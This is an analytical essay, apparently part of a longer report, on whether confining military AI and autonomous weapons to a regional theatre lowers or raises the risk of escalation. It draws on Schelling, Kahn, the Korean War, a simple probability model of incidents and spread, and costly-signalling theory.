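# Military AI in regional theatres and the risk of escalation

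## What it means to confine military AI to a region

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, plan strikes and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. They often field these systems in one region first. For example, a navy might try uncrewed boats in one gulf, or an army might use self-guiding drones on one front. Confining a system to one region should limit the damage if it fails, but it could also make the system more dangerous if governments use force more readily where they expect the damage to stay contained. Which of these happens depends partly on what actually stays inside the region, since machines are not the only things that can cross its border.

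### Theatres and bounded deployment

The military word for such a region is "theatre". The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), the official US glossary, defines a theatre as the area for which the head of a geographic combatant command, one of the US regional headquarters, is responsible. ASEMS's *Definitions*, a British Ministry of Defence glossary, defines it as an area of armed conflict surrounded by areas where no combat takes place. Fighting does not change a theatre's borders under the American definition, but under the British one the theatre grows as the war spreads, so a promise to keep a weapon "in theatre" would set a limit that moves with the fighting.

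Four current examples show how much theatres differ. In Ukraine, two armies are fighting a land war. The United States fought Iran in 2026 on the shore of the Persian Gulf, a waterway full of other countries' merchant ships. In the Korean demilitarised zone, two armies face each other across a line that both know well. The Taiwan Strait has no agreed line, because China regards Taiwan as its own territory. Under the British definition, neither Korea nor the Taiwan Strait is a theatre until shooting starts, although war plans have long included both.

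Bounded deployment means fielding a weapon or an AI system only inside a stated region. One government may set the limit for itself, several may agree on it, or engineers may build it into the system, for instance with a geofence. A geofence is software that stops a machine from moving or firing outside set coordinates. Article 36 (2025), a British group that works on weapons law, noted that a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons would restrict target types, duration and scale as well as geographical scope.

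Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, described a hypothetical case close to pure regional confinement. A state sets up a naval blockade with uncrewed vessels, leaves them permanently in autonomous mode and programs them to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. The rule for the machines is entirely spatial, but the consequences of a shot may extend beyond the blockaded area.

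### Autonomous weapons, decision support and command networks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UN expert group's provisional wording, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly characterises such a weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that, as a result, the person who switches the weapon on may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person makes the targeting decisions. Not every autonomous weapon needs AI, since a sensor and a preset description of the target can be enough. Usage varies. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, groups remote-controlled drones under "automated" systems and keeps "autonomous" for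 machines with AI that can choose targets and adapt.

A decision-support system sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions, but leaves the attack to people. A command network carries reports from sensors and units to headquarters, and orders back. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) list command, intelligence, autonomy, logistics and training among the main military uses of AI. They see a risk of unintended escalation from faster AI-assisted decisions as well as from autonomous machines. A rule that covers only weapons would therefore not address the risk from faster decisions.

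The best-documented system in service is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, marks possible targets on a screen and proposes a weapon for each. NATO acquired a version in March 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports figures that two Pentagon officials gave in September. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 after the campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, had begun. It helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or about 340 a day. The total does not show how many of the targets the software proposed or how long anyone spent checking each one.

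Maven is also becoming a command network. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes it as a command-and-control system now also used for logistics, force readiness and operational modelling.

Evidence on autonomous weapons is thinner. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report of November 2026, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as conflicts where weapons with autonomous functions have raised concern. Human oversight of these weapons varies, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. The law of war applies to all of these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous ones. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 on two more years of work towards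 an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one. For now, a state that keeps its autonomous weapons inside a region does so mostly by choice and can reverse that decision.

### Four things that can stay inside a region or leave it

The easiest limit to write down is where the machine may go, which can be set by a patrol area or a geofence. An opponent with radar can see whether a boat has crossed the boundary, but cannot see the software meant to keep it inside. A geofence also works only as well as the boat can determine its own position.

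A missile strike inside a theatre can alter the military balance outside it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study of escalation for the US Air Force, recounts a warning about this from the political scientist Barry Posen in the 1980s. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines to win the regional fight, and Moscow might have concluded that it was losing its ability to detect and answer a nuclear first strike.

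**Location of data, computing and command.** Maven's software serves every US combatant command, so a faulty update could in principle affect several theatres at once, even if the hardware is regional. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in Harper's report that the department wants computing power in its "priority theaters" and in containers near the fighting. He also said that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data and is seeking money for government-owned ones. If those centres are outside the theatre but help to choose targets inside it, an enemy has a military reason to attack them.

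Neutral crews, allied troops and foreign advisers in a region give their governments a stake in what happens there. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War targeted Britain's supplies, but American ships and passengers crossed the same waters. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that the campaign brought the United States into the war far sooner than Germany had expected. An autonomous weapon that stays inside its geofence can also draw another country into a war if it sinks a ship carrying that country's citizens.

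In a single incident, a system can meet the limit on its position and break most of the others. For example, an autonomous boat could stay inside its patrol box in a gulf, receive a target list from a model on another continent, and hit a tanker under the flag of a state that had no part in the war.

### How a war grows

*Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one side considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one attack on air defences purely because the weapon suited the job. No one had yet used cruise missiles in that conflict, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders read the attack as a major escalation, even though the fighting had not spread beyond Bosnia. A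 conflict can also grow gradually without crossing any clear threshold. American submarines went from sinking few Japanese merchant ships early in the Second World War to ruining Japan's economy, with no single step that changed the terms of the war.

Vertical escalation is a rise in intensity, for example from drones to ballistic missiles or from military targets to cities. Horizontal escalation is a spread to new areas or new states. A geographic limit applies most directly to horizontal escalation and may do nothing to prevent vertical escalation. Some actions are both. Bombing that moves gradually closer to a capital is more intense and reaches new areas, and a blockade of an enemy's homeland during a regional war can also count as both. Some writers define horizontal escalation more broadly. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, includes changes in timing and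 moves into other domains, such as cyberspace. By that definition, a cyberattack in response to a shot at sea is horizontal escalation even if every target is in the same region.

Escalation can also come about in different ways. A hypothetical coastal state that patrols a strait with autonomous boats can illustrate each of them.

- Deliberate escalation: the state is losing at sea, so its government orders the boats to attack an enemy port that they had spared until then. It knows that the enemy will regard this as a new stage of the war.
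- Inadvertent escalation: the navy moves the patrol line three miles outward to get better radar coverage. The enemy takes the move for the start of a blockade and bombs the boats' base.
- Accidental escalation: a boat's software mistakes a coastguard cutter for a missile craft and sinks it. Nobody in authority wanted any such attack.

The remedies differ as well. Threats may deter a deliberate step, but they cannot deter an inadvertent one, because the government taking it does not realise that it is escalating. That government needs to learn where the other side's threshold lies. Accidents call for testing, training and strict rules for the use of force. *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that these remedies can conflict. Measures to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and reassurance meant to prevent misunderstanding may tempt the enemy to push harder.

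Autonomous weapons are hard to place in this scheme. Suppose an autonomous boat in the strait fires on a ship that crossed the line, as its program requires. The attack was not a malfunction, because officers chose the rule and activated the boat. But no one decided to attack that particular ship at that moment, and the government might have held fire if anyone had asked. The other side sees only that the ship was sunk. The essay in The Forge argues that an opponent in a tense moment may have trouble telling a machine's error from a deliberate attack, and may respond as if it were deliberate.

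### The comparison

Asking whether bounded deployment is dangerous makes little sense without an alternative to compare it with. There are at least three alternatives, and the answer may differ for each.

One alternative is not to deploy the machines, and comparing deployment with this alternative means asking what they add to the region. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives reasons for and against deployment. Weapons within the enemy's reach are a tempting target if they look very threatening but are hard to defend. But a force that lacks some capability may have no proportionate reply to an attack, and must then choose between not responding and overreacting.

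Compared with deploying military AI worldwide, confining it to one region prevents the clashes it would have caused elsewhere. This reduces the total number of clashes unless commanders use the machines so much more freely inside the region that the additional clashes there offset the ones prevented.

The comparison with crewed forces is the most thoroughly researched and the easiest to get wrong. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, separates two questions that public debate tends to merge: whether drones make states readier to start using force, and whether a crisis grows once an opponent has shot one down. Lin-Greenberg reasons that losing a drone provokes less anger than losing a crew and creates less need to strike back. The Forge's essay stresses moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else, or no one, bears the consequences. Both can be right, because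 the expected number of escalations to a wider war is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of clashes in a period and *p* is the chance that any one of them escalates. In an invented example, ten clashes between crewed forces with a 2 per cent chance each give 0.2 expected escalations, while thirty clashes with uncrewed machines at 1 per cent each give 0.3. Each clash is half as dangerous, but there are three times as many, so the total rises by half.

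This comparison also assumes that a crewed aircraft or ship would otherwise have done the job. If no commander would have sent a pilot on a drone's mission, the drone flight should be compared with no mission at all.

The testable question is whether keeping a given type of system inside a given theatre, compared with one named alternative, changes the number of clashes or the chance that a clash grows more violent or spreads. The effects on violence and spread may differ, since a limit that keeps a war in one strait could make it bloodier there.

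No single kind of evidence can settle whether a regional limit will hold. Theory can show how a limit might hold or fail, but not how often. The history of older weapons shows what governments did under real pressure, but the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, observes that truly inadvertent wars are rare, which leaves little data for estimating how often they occur. Wargames and experiments can isolate a cause. Lin-Greenberg, for example, gave national security practitioners the same crisis and varied only whether the downed aircraft had a crew. But the players face no real losses, and leaders often cannot know how they would respond until an attack happens. Researchers can repeat simulations with language models hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. The results describe the models, which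 matters if staffs take advice from them, but they are weak evidence about how governments behave. Reports from the wars of 2025 and 2026 concern real systems in real theatres, but they seldom establish what the machine did and what a person decided, and they cannot show what would have happened without the machine.

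## Theory: when a geographic limit holds

Governments at war seldom negotiate geographic limits on the fighting, yet many wars have stayed inside one region. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained this as tacit bargaining, in which each side shows by its conduct which limits it will respect and watches whether the other does the same. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that two sides that cannot talk freely tend to settle on limits that each would have picked out on its own.

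### Conspicuous lines

Schelling tested the idea informally with a map. Each player commanded one of two opposing forces and, without communicating with the other player, had to draw the line that their troops would occupy. Everyone wanted as much land as possible, but a battle would follow if the two lines overlapped or left a sizeable gap. Of 43 players, 28 drew the line exactly along a river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a battle. The river stood out because it was the only one, not because it divided the land fairly. There were several roads, so a player who chose one could not know which the other side would choose.

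Schelling concluded from games like this that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives. In the Second World War the main belligerents kept to "no gas". A rule such as "gas only against soldiers" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and the two sides had no way to settle them. Similarly, an army that falls back to a river can expect the enemy to believe that it will stand there, but if it retreats another kilometre, no spot is a more obvious place to stop than the next. The sides may also have to accept a line that favours one of them, because they could not find a fairer one without talking.

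A parlour game with no real losses is weak evidence of how armies behave, and Schelling did not rely much on it. He wrote that the limits in Korea and the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War were more persuasive than his own analysis, which could only help people know where to look for such limits.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out three ways a war can escalate, which the RAND study *Dangerous Thresholds* lists from his *On Escalation* (1965): increasing the intensity, widening the area, and "compounding" escalation, which the study interprets as doing both at once. A threat to widen the area can fail. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration suggested answering a Soviet attack on Western Europe with attacks in places where the United States was stronger, such as Cuba or the Far East. The proposal failed because Moscow might not have minded losing those places if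 it was winning in Europe.

In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn argued that the more artificial the limits of a war are, the clearer they are and "perhaps the more reliable". He also held that governments hold back from escalating mostly because they fear the other side will overreact, rather than because of the drawbacks of the step itself. He warned that governments can seldom restore a convention once someone has shattered it.

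Richard Smoke, who studied five historical wars in the 1970s, defined escalation as an action that crosses a "saliency", a feature that marks the current limits of a war, by someone who cannot know all the consequences. Kirkus Reviews, which quotes this definition, complained that Smoke drew few general rules from the five wars. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) defines the term more exactly. A barrier is a saliency if both sides know for certain whether anyone has crossed it and crossing it is a substantial escalation.

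Real barriers often fall short of that standard, because the two sides may not share a threshold. During the 1995 campaign in Bosnia, the two sides misunderstood each other over geography as well as cruise missiles. NATO unknowingly crossed a geographic line inside the theatre when it extended its attacks on air defences from the east of the country to the west, which it did as soon as it had enough aircraft. According to RAND, the planners considered this routine, but the Serbs took it for a deliberate and significant escalation.

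### The limits of the Korean War

The Korean War of 1950–1953 is the usual example of a large war that stayed inside a region. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) lists what each side left alone, in a passage excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and Chinese Manchuria. The communist side did not attack American bases in Japan or ships on the open sea, and did not bomb the vital area around the South Korean port of Pusan. Manchuria and Japan were thus sanctuaries. Within these limits, the fighting was as dense as in the campaigns of the world wars.

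Schelling called the Yalu "doubly distinctive" because it was both a river and a national border. The water on the peninsula's other sides also helped. But the Yalu limit took hold only after another line had failed.

In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command drove the North Korean army back across the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas, and kept going north. China then entered the war. Historians long assumed that it did so because the forces were approaching the Yalu River, on its border. Later work with Chinese records, which RAND cites, suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the warning. Both sides knew where the parallel was, but that was not enough to make it hold as a limit.

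China also gave up a chance to make its threshold clear when it sent troops into Korea in secret. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* quotes Schelling, who found the secrecy hard to explain. A conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop at about the level of Pyongyang. Secrecy gave China a stunning tactical surprise, but it meant the entry could not deter anyone.

The Soviet Union concealed its part in the Korean War with a different result. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jet fighters against American aircraft from airfields in Manchuria. The planes carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and Moscow kept them away from the front so that no pilot would be captured. American officials learned of the pilots but did not make it public. Schelling mentions that some people at the time thought organised combat between Soviet and American troops would by itself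 amount to general war. He doubted this, but an open admission would have put Washington under pressure to act on that view. The limit survived the breach, probably in part because neither government acknowledged it.

China's concealment contributed to one escalation in Korea, because China needed its opponent to see the threat it was hiding. Moscow's concealment may have prevented another, since it hid a fact that its opponent preferred not to discuss. We cannot tell from one war how much of the restraint came from geography, because both camps also feared a general war with nuclear weapons. That fear might have confined the fighting to Korea even if the border had been less distinct.

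### Four conditions, and how AI bears on them

These works and the Korean case suggest four conditions for a geographic limit to hold: the line must be visible, both sides must recognise it as a limit, both must be able to detect breaches, and both must gain by keeping it. Manzo, writing in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, gives a similar list for a conventional war between the United States and China. The two governments would need similar understandings of escalation, ways to convey the limits they expect, and clear expectations about what follows a breach. Manzo adds that American restraint would soon become unworkable if China did not reciprocate.

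An opponent can see a coastline as easily when the vessel is an uncrewed boat as when it is a frigate, but the open sea has few visible boundaries. Writing about the strait between Taiwan and mainland China, Schelling observed that all movement is a matter of degree except at the water's edge. An attack on a shore ends the tacit agreement between the two sides, but a boat that patrols two miles further out than last week may or may not mean anything. A patrol box that exists only as coordinates in a boat's software is therefore a poor limit unless its owner publishes it.

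A rule such as "no armed uncrewed boats outside the gulf" differs from the alternatives in kind rather than degree, like the rule against poison gas in war. A limit such as "only modest autonomy" is a matter of degree, and an opponent could not see a software update that broke it.

It is harder to tell whether the equipment supporting the machines falls inside a geographic limit. Schelling considered a similar problem in *Arms and Influence*, where he imagined a war in Iran in which Soviet aircraft fly from bases inside the Soviet Union, north of the Caucasus. In the excerpts on Isegoria, he suggests that an American attack on those bases might pass as an extension of the local theatre, but calls it risky, since limited war had usually meant that the homelands of the two main adversaries stayed untouched. Kahn's 44-step ladder, as reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation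 Ladder*, has a group of steps for "violating the central sanctuary". A data centre that picks targets for a distant front raises the same question as the Soviet airfields, and it is less obviously part of the war.

Governments have difficulty recognizing whether a new weapon crosses a limit, because no precedent establishes what its arrival means. During the Bosnian campaign, the Italian government refused to let the United States base F-117 stealth bombers in Italy because it considered the move highly escalatory. American commanders saw little political difference between bombs from an F-117 and the same bombs from an ordinary F-16. Governments could disagree in the same way about an autonomous boat. Because it has no crew, its owner might think it intrudes less than a warship, while the coastal state might find it more alarming because no one on board could call off an attack.

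A geographic limit is also hard to maintain when one side crosses it gradually. North Vietnamese forces used neutral Laos and Cambodia extensively before American forces launched major operations there. Yet RAND notes that it was the American operations that many people, including Americans, regarded as a significant escalation. Small uncrewed craft could similarly cross a line for months without anyone treating it as a breach, so that the first large response appears to be the escalation.

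Schelling's games also had only a few players. Womack argues in *Contra Schelling* that coercion has become less effective since the Cold War because more actors have a say and the issues between them are more entangled. Tacit limits may be less effective for the same reasons. In the Persian Gulf, the United States and Iran are not the only ones who would need to recognise a limit, because other coastal states and the owners of merchant ships can also cause incidents.

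AI probably helps most with detecting breaches. Software can watch a boundary continuously and compare radar, radio and satellite data. But it also produces false alarms, which can outnumber real ones. Suppose 10,000 vessels approach a line in a year, ten of them are intruders, and the software classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag about ten intruders and about 100 harmless vessels. A false alarm can have serious consequences even with people in charge. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against an attack that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response, and Congress authorised the use of force.

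Detecting a crossing does not reveal its purpose either. On 24 August 1940, a small group of German aircraft bombed London by accident. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin its long bombing campaign against British cities. If a machine with a faulty position fix had strayed over London despite its geofence, the British would have had no more reason to believe it was an accident than they had in 1940. Machine records might support the claim of an accident, but if allies or the press receive the same data, governments could find it harder to do as Washington did in Korea and stay silent about a breach.

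The last condition, that both sides gain from the limit, depends mostly on who is winning. In 1991 Iraq, which could not counter the air attacks on it, fired missiles at Israel in the hope of changing the course of the war. Israel stayed out, but the geographic limit no longer had value for Iraq. RAND describes a general tendency for thresholds that once looked forbidding to become easier to cross as losses mount. If AI gives one side a large advantage inside a theatre, it also gives the other side a reason to move the war elsewhere. A regional limit is therefore most likely to hold when the AI systems used within it are not decisive, which is also when governments have the least reason to deploy them.

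### The case that confinement lowers risk

The argument for confinement can run as follows.

1. A machine can malfunction or misjudge a target only where its owner has deployed it.
2. Inside a region with a conspicuous boundary, each side can tell a local incident from the start of a general attack.
3. Each side has cities, bases or trade outside the region that it would expose by widening the war.
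4. A smaller share of incidents will therefore lead to a wider war.
5. The number of incidents will not rise enough to cancel this gain.

The Korean War supports the middle step of the argument, since each side had a sanctuary to lose. Schelling adds a reason why forces already in the theatre can help a geographic limit hold. A local attack sets the area of the fighting, and a reply in the same area stays within it. A reply elsewhere is harder to interpret, because the side it hits cannot tell what limits the retaliating side now has in mind. A state with suitable machines in the theatre can reply there and need not look for a target elsewhere.

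The argument is weak in two places. It assumes that an incident will look local, which may not be true if the machine sinks a neutral ship or the victim believes that the attack came from a distant headquarters. It also doesn't show why the number of incidents should stay about the same. Schelling recognized this second problem when he wrote that a government's willingness to start a war, or to take steps that could lead to one, may depend on its confidence that the war would stay limited. He compared this to two people who may have to parachute from the same plane. If one of them is sure that they could find each other on the ground, he may be careless with the plane. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limits in advance because uncertainty about them would make Washington more cautious.

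### The case that confinement raises risk

Schelling's worry is closely related to the stability–instability paradox, which RAND traces to 1961 work by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. If both sides expect a nuclear war to be ruinous, one of them may feel free to use force just below the nuclear level, confident that the other will not escalate. Many analysts see Pakistan's incursion at Kargil in 1999 as an example. Even without nuclear weapons, a trusted regional limit could similarly encourage the use of force within the region, and autonomous weapons would add to this effect.

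1. Before using force, leaders weigh what a small war would cost and the chance that it would become a large one.
2. Uncrewed and autonomous weapons lower the first cost, because fewer of a country's own soldiers die.
3. A trusted regional limit lowers the perceived chance of a large war.
4. Leaders therefore use force more often, or run risks that they would otherwise have avoided.
5. If clashes multiply by more than the chance of spread per clash falls, a wider war becomes more likely overall.

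Kilgour and Zagare analysed a game that helps to show when the fourth step follows, although it has nothing to do with machines. A challenger decides whether to start a conflict. The defender can give way, respond in kind or escalate, and the challenger can then escalate in turn. In the standard version, both players prefer peace to a limited conflict. If each also knows the other's preferences, limited conflict never occurs, because either the challenger holds back or the defender gives way at once. Limited conflicts appear mainly when the challenger is unsure whether the defender will respond in kind. Sometimes the challenger wrongly guesses that the defender will give way, meets a limited response, and stops there because it expects any further step to bring all-out conflict. Kilgour and Zagare count Korea in 1950 among the real examples.

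A limited war can, however, break out without anyone misjudging anything if the defender's response would not hurt the challenger enough to make peace the better choice. Kilgour and Zagare's example is Prussia's war with Austria in 1866. Austria's threat to fight did not deter the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck, but a believable French threat to protect Austria's integrity appears to have kept the war limited. Autonomous weapons could produce a similar situation. The threat of a response in kind may not deter anyone if it would destroy only replaceable boats, while fear of a wider war keeps the fighting at a low level. States could then come to use small wars as a regular tool of policy.

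But cheap machines are also available to the defender. A government that would hesitate to send sailors to contest a patrol zone might readily send uncrewed boats, which makes its threat to respond more believable. In Kilgour and Zagare's game with full information, a defender with believable threats at both levels deters the challenger. Uncrewed weapons therefore strengthen deterrence by making a response more likely, but weaken it by making the response less damaging. The second effect will tend to be larger where the two sides can fight over empty water. It should be smaller where ports, crews or civilians are within reach, because a response there can harm more than hardware.

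The paradox also depends on what leaders believe. Kahn's point about overreaction implies that governments stay careful as long as they doubt that the other side will keep to the limit. A limit that works but nobody fully trusts would give much of the protection with less temptation. It is hard to see how a government could aim for that, because publishing the line and rehearsing restraint make the limit both more effective and more trusted. Not every additional clash carries the old risk, either, given the restraint that players in wargames have shown after losing drones.

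### A model of incidents and spread

The two arguments disagree about the number of clashes and the chance that each one spreads, and a simple model extends the earlier product of the two to a period of years. Let λ be the number of incidents per year and *q* the chance that any one of them spreads into a wider war. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, the ones that spread occur at a rate of λ*q* per year. The chance that none spreads in *T* years is then exp(−λ*qT*), so the chance of at least one wider war is

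P = 1 − exp(−λ*qT*).

The following values are invented. Without confinement, ten incidents occur a year, each with a 0.002 chance of spreading. Confinement lowers that chance to 0.0005.

| Case | Incidents per year (λ) | Chance that one spreads (*q*) | Expected spreads per year (λ*q*) | Chance of a wider war in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confinement | 10 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Confinement | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 4.9% |
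| Confinement | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 9.5% |
| Confinement | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Confinement | 60 | 0.0005 | 0.030 | 25.9% |

Confinement lowers the risk only while incidents stay below 40 a year, which is 0.020 divided by 0.0005. More generally, if confinement cuts the chance of spread to a quarter of its previous level, it helps as long as incidents do not quadruple. This break-even point does not depend on the length of the period.

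The model includes only the risk of a wider war, not the harm done inside the region. At 40 incidents a year, that risk is the same as without confinement, but the region has four times as many incidents. If a wider war does 1,000 times as much harm as a local incident (again an invented number), each incident causes an expected 3 units of harm without confinement (1 for the incident itself and 2 for the risk of spread) and 1.5 units with it. Ten incidents at 3 units equal twenty at 1.5, so the break-even point drops from 40 incidents a year to 20. It drops further if the local fighting also becomes more violent.

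Incidents are also not independent. They cluster in crises, when commanders are tense and each clash affects how they interpret the next. Suppose that *q* under confinement rises from 0.0005 to 0.01 in one year out of ten, while incidents stay at ten a year. The ten-year risk then rises from 4.9 to 13.5 per cent. More than two-thirds of the expected spreads fall in that single year, so an estimate based on calm years would miss most of the risk.

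The chance of spread can also change over time. Kahn thought that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third use of a nuclear weapon than after the first, because each use would weaken the barrier. Repeated breaches of a regional limit could weaken it in the same way. But a limit can also grow stronger the longer it is observed. Schelling argued that the years without nuclear use were part of the reason for continued restraint. A government can also decide to widen a war without any incident, as Iraq tried to do in 1991. A fuller model would add a separate rate for such decisions. Confinement could raise that rate if it leaves one side losing.

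The formula's most serious omission is the link between λ and *q*. By the logic of the stability–instability paradox, λ rises because leaders believe that *q* has fallen. If they overestimate the fall, the region gets the additional incidents without the full protection. They would be slow to learn of their mistake from experience. After 100 incidents without a spread, an analyst could rule out only values of *q* above about 0.03 at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 0.03 is 15 times the higher of the two invented values. Showing that *q* is below 0.002 would take about 1,500 incidents without a spread, or 150 years at ten a year.

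## Theory: crisis signalling with AI systems, and agreements meant to repair it

Whether an incident spreads depends partly on how the other side interprets it. Governments often send forces to a region to signal, for example, that they will defend an ally or will go no further than a certain line. AI changes how easily an opponent can understand and believe these signals, and diplomats have begun to look for ways to limit the damage.

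### Costly signals

A government that is bluffing can make the same statements as one that is serious, so words alone seldom convince an opponent. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make a message believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating "audience costs", the political damage they would suffer at home if they failed to carry out a threat.

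A hypothetical dispute over a reef shows how sunk costs can signal resolve. A resolved government values the reef at 40 and an unresolved one values it at 10. The opponent does not know which kind it faces, but will give way if it believes the government is resolved. If sending a fleet as a show of force costs 20, a resolved government still gains 20, but an unresolved one would lose 10, so it keeps its fleet at home. The opponent can therefore infer resolve from the fleet's arrival. If sending the fleet costs only 4, both kinds of government would gain by doing so, and the opponent cannot tell from its arrival which kind it faces.

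Tied hands work by changing what a government will do. Suppose the unresolved government would lose 15 by fighting and nothing by backing down, so it backs down if challenged. If its leader has publicly promised to fight, and it would lose 20 by breaking the promise, fighting becomes the smaller loss. In Fearon's game models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

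Real deployments, such as a brigade on a border, often cost money and would also be embarrassing for the government to withdraw under pressure. Schelling's best-known example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to hold the city. The garrison made the American commitment believable because Washington could hardly have stood aside once its soldiers had died.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types. Instalment costs are paid in the future, like the upkeep of a base abroad. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but a government can partly recover them later, depending on what happens. Air-raid shelters, for example, repay their cost only if war comes. In Quek's experiments, all four types improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low.

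*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It warns that these signals can conflict with security and privacy, because a government may have to reveal how a system works to show what it intends. Signals can also confuse some of the people who receive them. CSET therefore recommends practising signalling in table-top exercises with competitors as well as allies.

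### What an uncrewed force conveys

Uncrewed boats may weaken both of Fearon's mechanisms. If they cut the cost of the show of force at the reef from 20 to 4, an unresolved government can afford it too. A resolved government could send five times as many boats to restore the signal, but the opponent might mistake such a large force for preparations to attack. The boats also have no crew whose deaths would make it hard for the government to back down. Lin-Greenberg argues that losing a drone creates less need to strike back. That helps calm a crisis after a clash, but a force that its owner can lose without retaliating is also an unconvincing deterrent.

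The effect may be smaller for a long deployment. Uncrewed boats can stay in a region for months, and their owner keeps paying for fuel, repairs and replacements. A state that sends scarce and expensive machines also gives up the chance to use them elsewhere.

A change in software is harder to use as a signal than a visible movement. When a warship points its guns at another vessel or turns away, the other captain can see it. Switching an uncrewed boat from asking permission before it fires to firing on its own may make it much more dangerous without any visible change. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that outsiders cannot directly observe a system's level of autonomy. The owner could announce the change, but an announcement takes almost no effort, and the owner could reverse the change a minute later. Players in wargames have nevertheless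 used autonomy settings as signals.

This matters most when a government wants to calm a crisis. It may have switched its boats to a safer mode, but its opponent has no reason to believe that. To convince its opponent, the government might have to tow the boats back to port and give up its patrols. Even a government with peaceful aims often has to give up something useful to reassure an opponent.

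An opponent may also read too much into what a machine does. When a crewed ship fires without permission, its government can blame the captain and hold a trial. An autonomous boat has no captain to blame, so the other side may assume the capital ordered the shot. The owner can say that the software failed, but a government that ordered the attack could say the same thing. Horowitz points out that it is hard to show that an incident involving software was an accident. If the same software runs on boats in other seas, the opponent may also expect attacks there and put its forces in those areas on alert.

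### Where AI could make signals clearer

AI could also help governments judge each other's forces and intentions. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) argues that deterrence is more likely to fail when information is incomplete, so software that gives a better picture of an adversary should strengthen it. The benefit depends on reliable algorithms and data with little bias. Software that compares months of satellite images could, for example, distinguish a routine rotation of ships from preparations for a landing. Similar monitoring might have shown Washington the Chinese troops secretly entering Korea in 1950.

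Horowitz suggests that speed can also help, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think and so reduce the pressure to respond to a false warning. But leaders have to trust the software to the right degree. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first trust a new technology too much and then, often after accidents, too little, before their expectations come to match its performance. If two rivals were at different points in this cycle, one might treat a false alarm as an attack while the other dismissed a real warning.

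A more drastic use of AI is to commit a government to carrying out a threat. A state could announce that its autonomous boats will fire on any warship that crosses a line and that no one will be able to stop them. Its opponent could then no longer hope that the state's leader would back down. Lonergan accepts that autonomy may make such a threat more credible if the state can demonstrate it. But deterrence also requires assuring an opponent that it will be safe if it complies. That assurance is weak if a machine's decision is hard to revoke, or if the opponent suspects that it is. A very fast response has the same drawback, since nobody can halt it when the opponent begins to back down.

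The commitment must also be public and hard to reverse. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to keep nuclear retaliation possible if an attack destroyed the leadership. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not reply, though whether the system was ever fully deployed is disputed. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone who did not know about it. With autonomous boats, a state can announce automatic fire but leave the setting off. The opponent could find out only by sending a ship across the line, which the announcement was meant to prevent.

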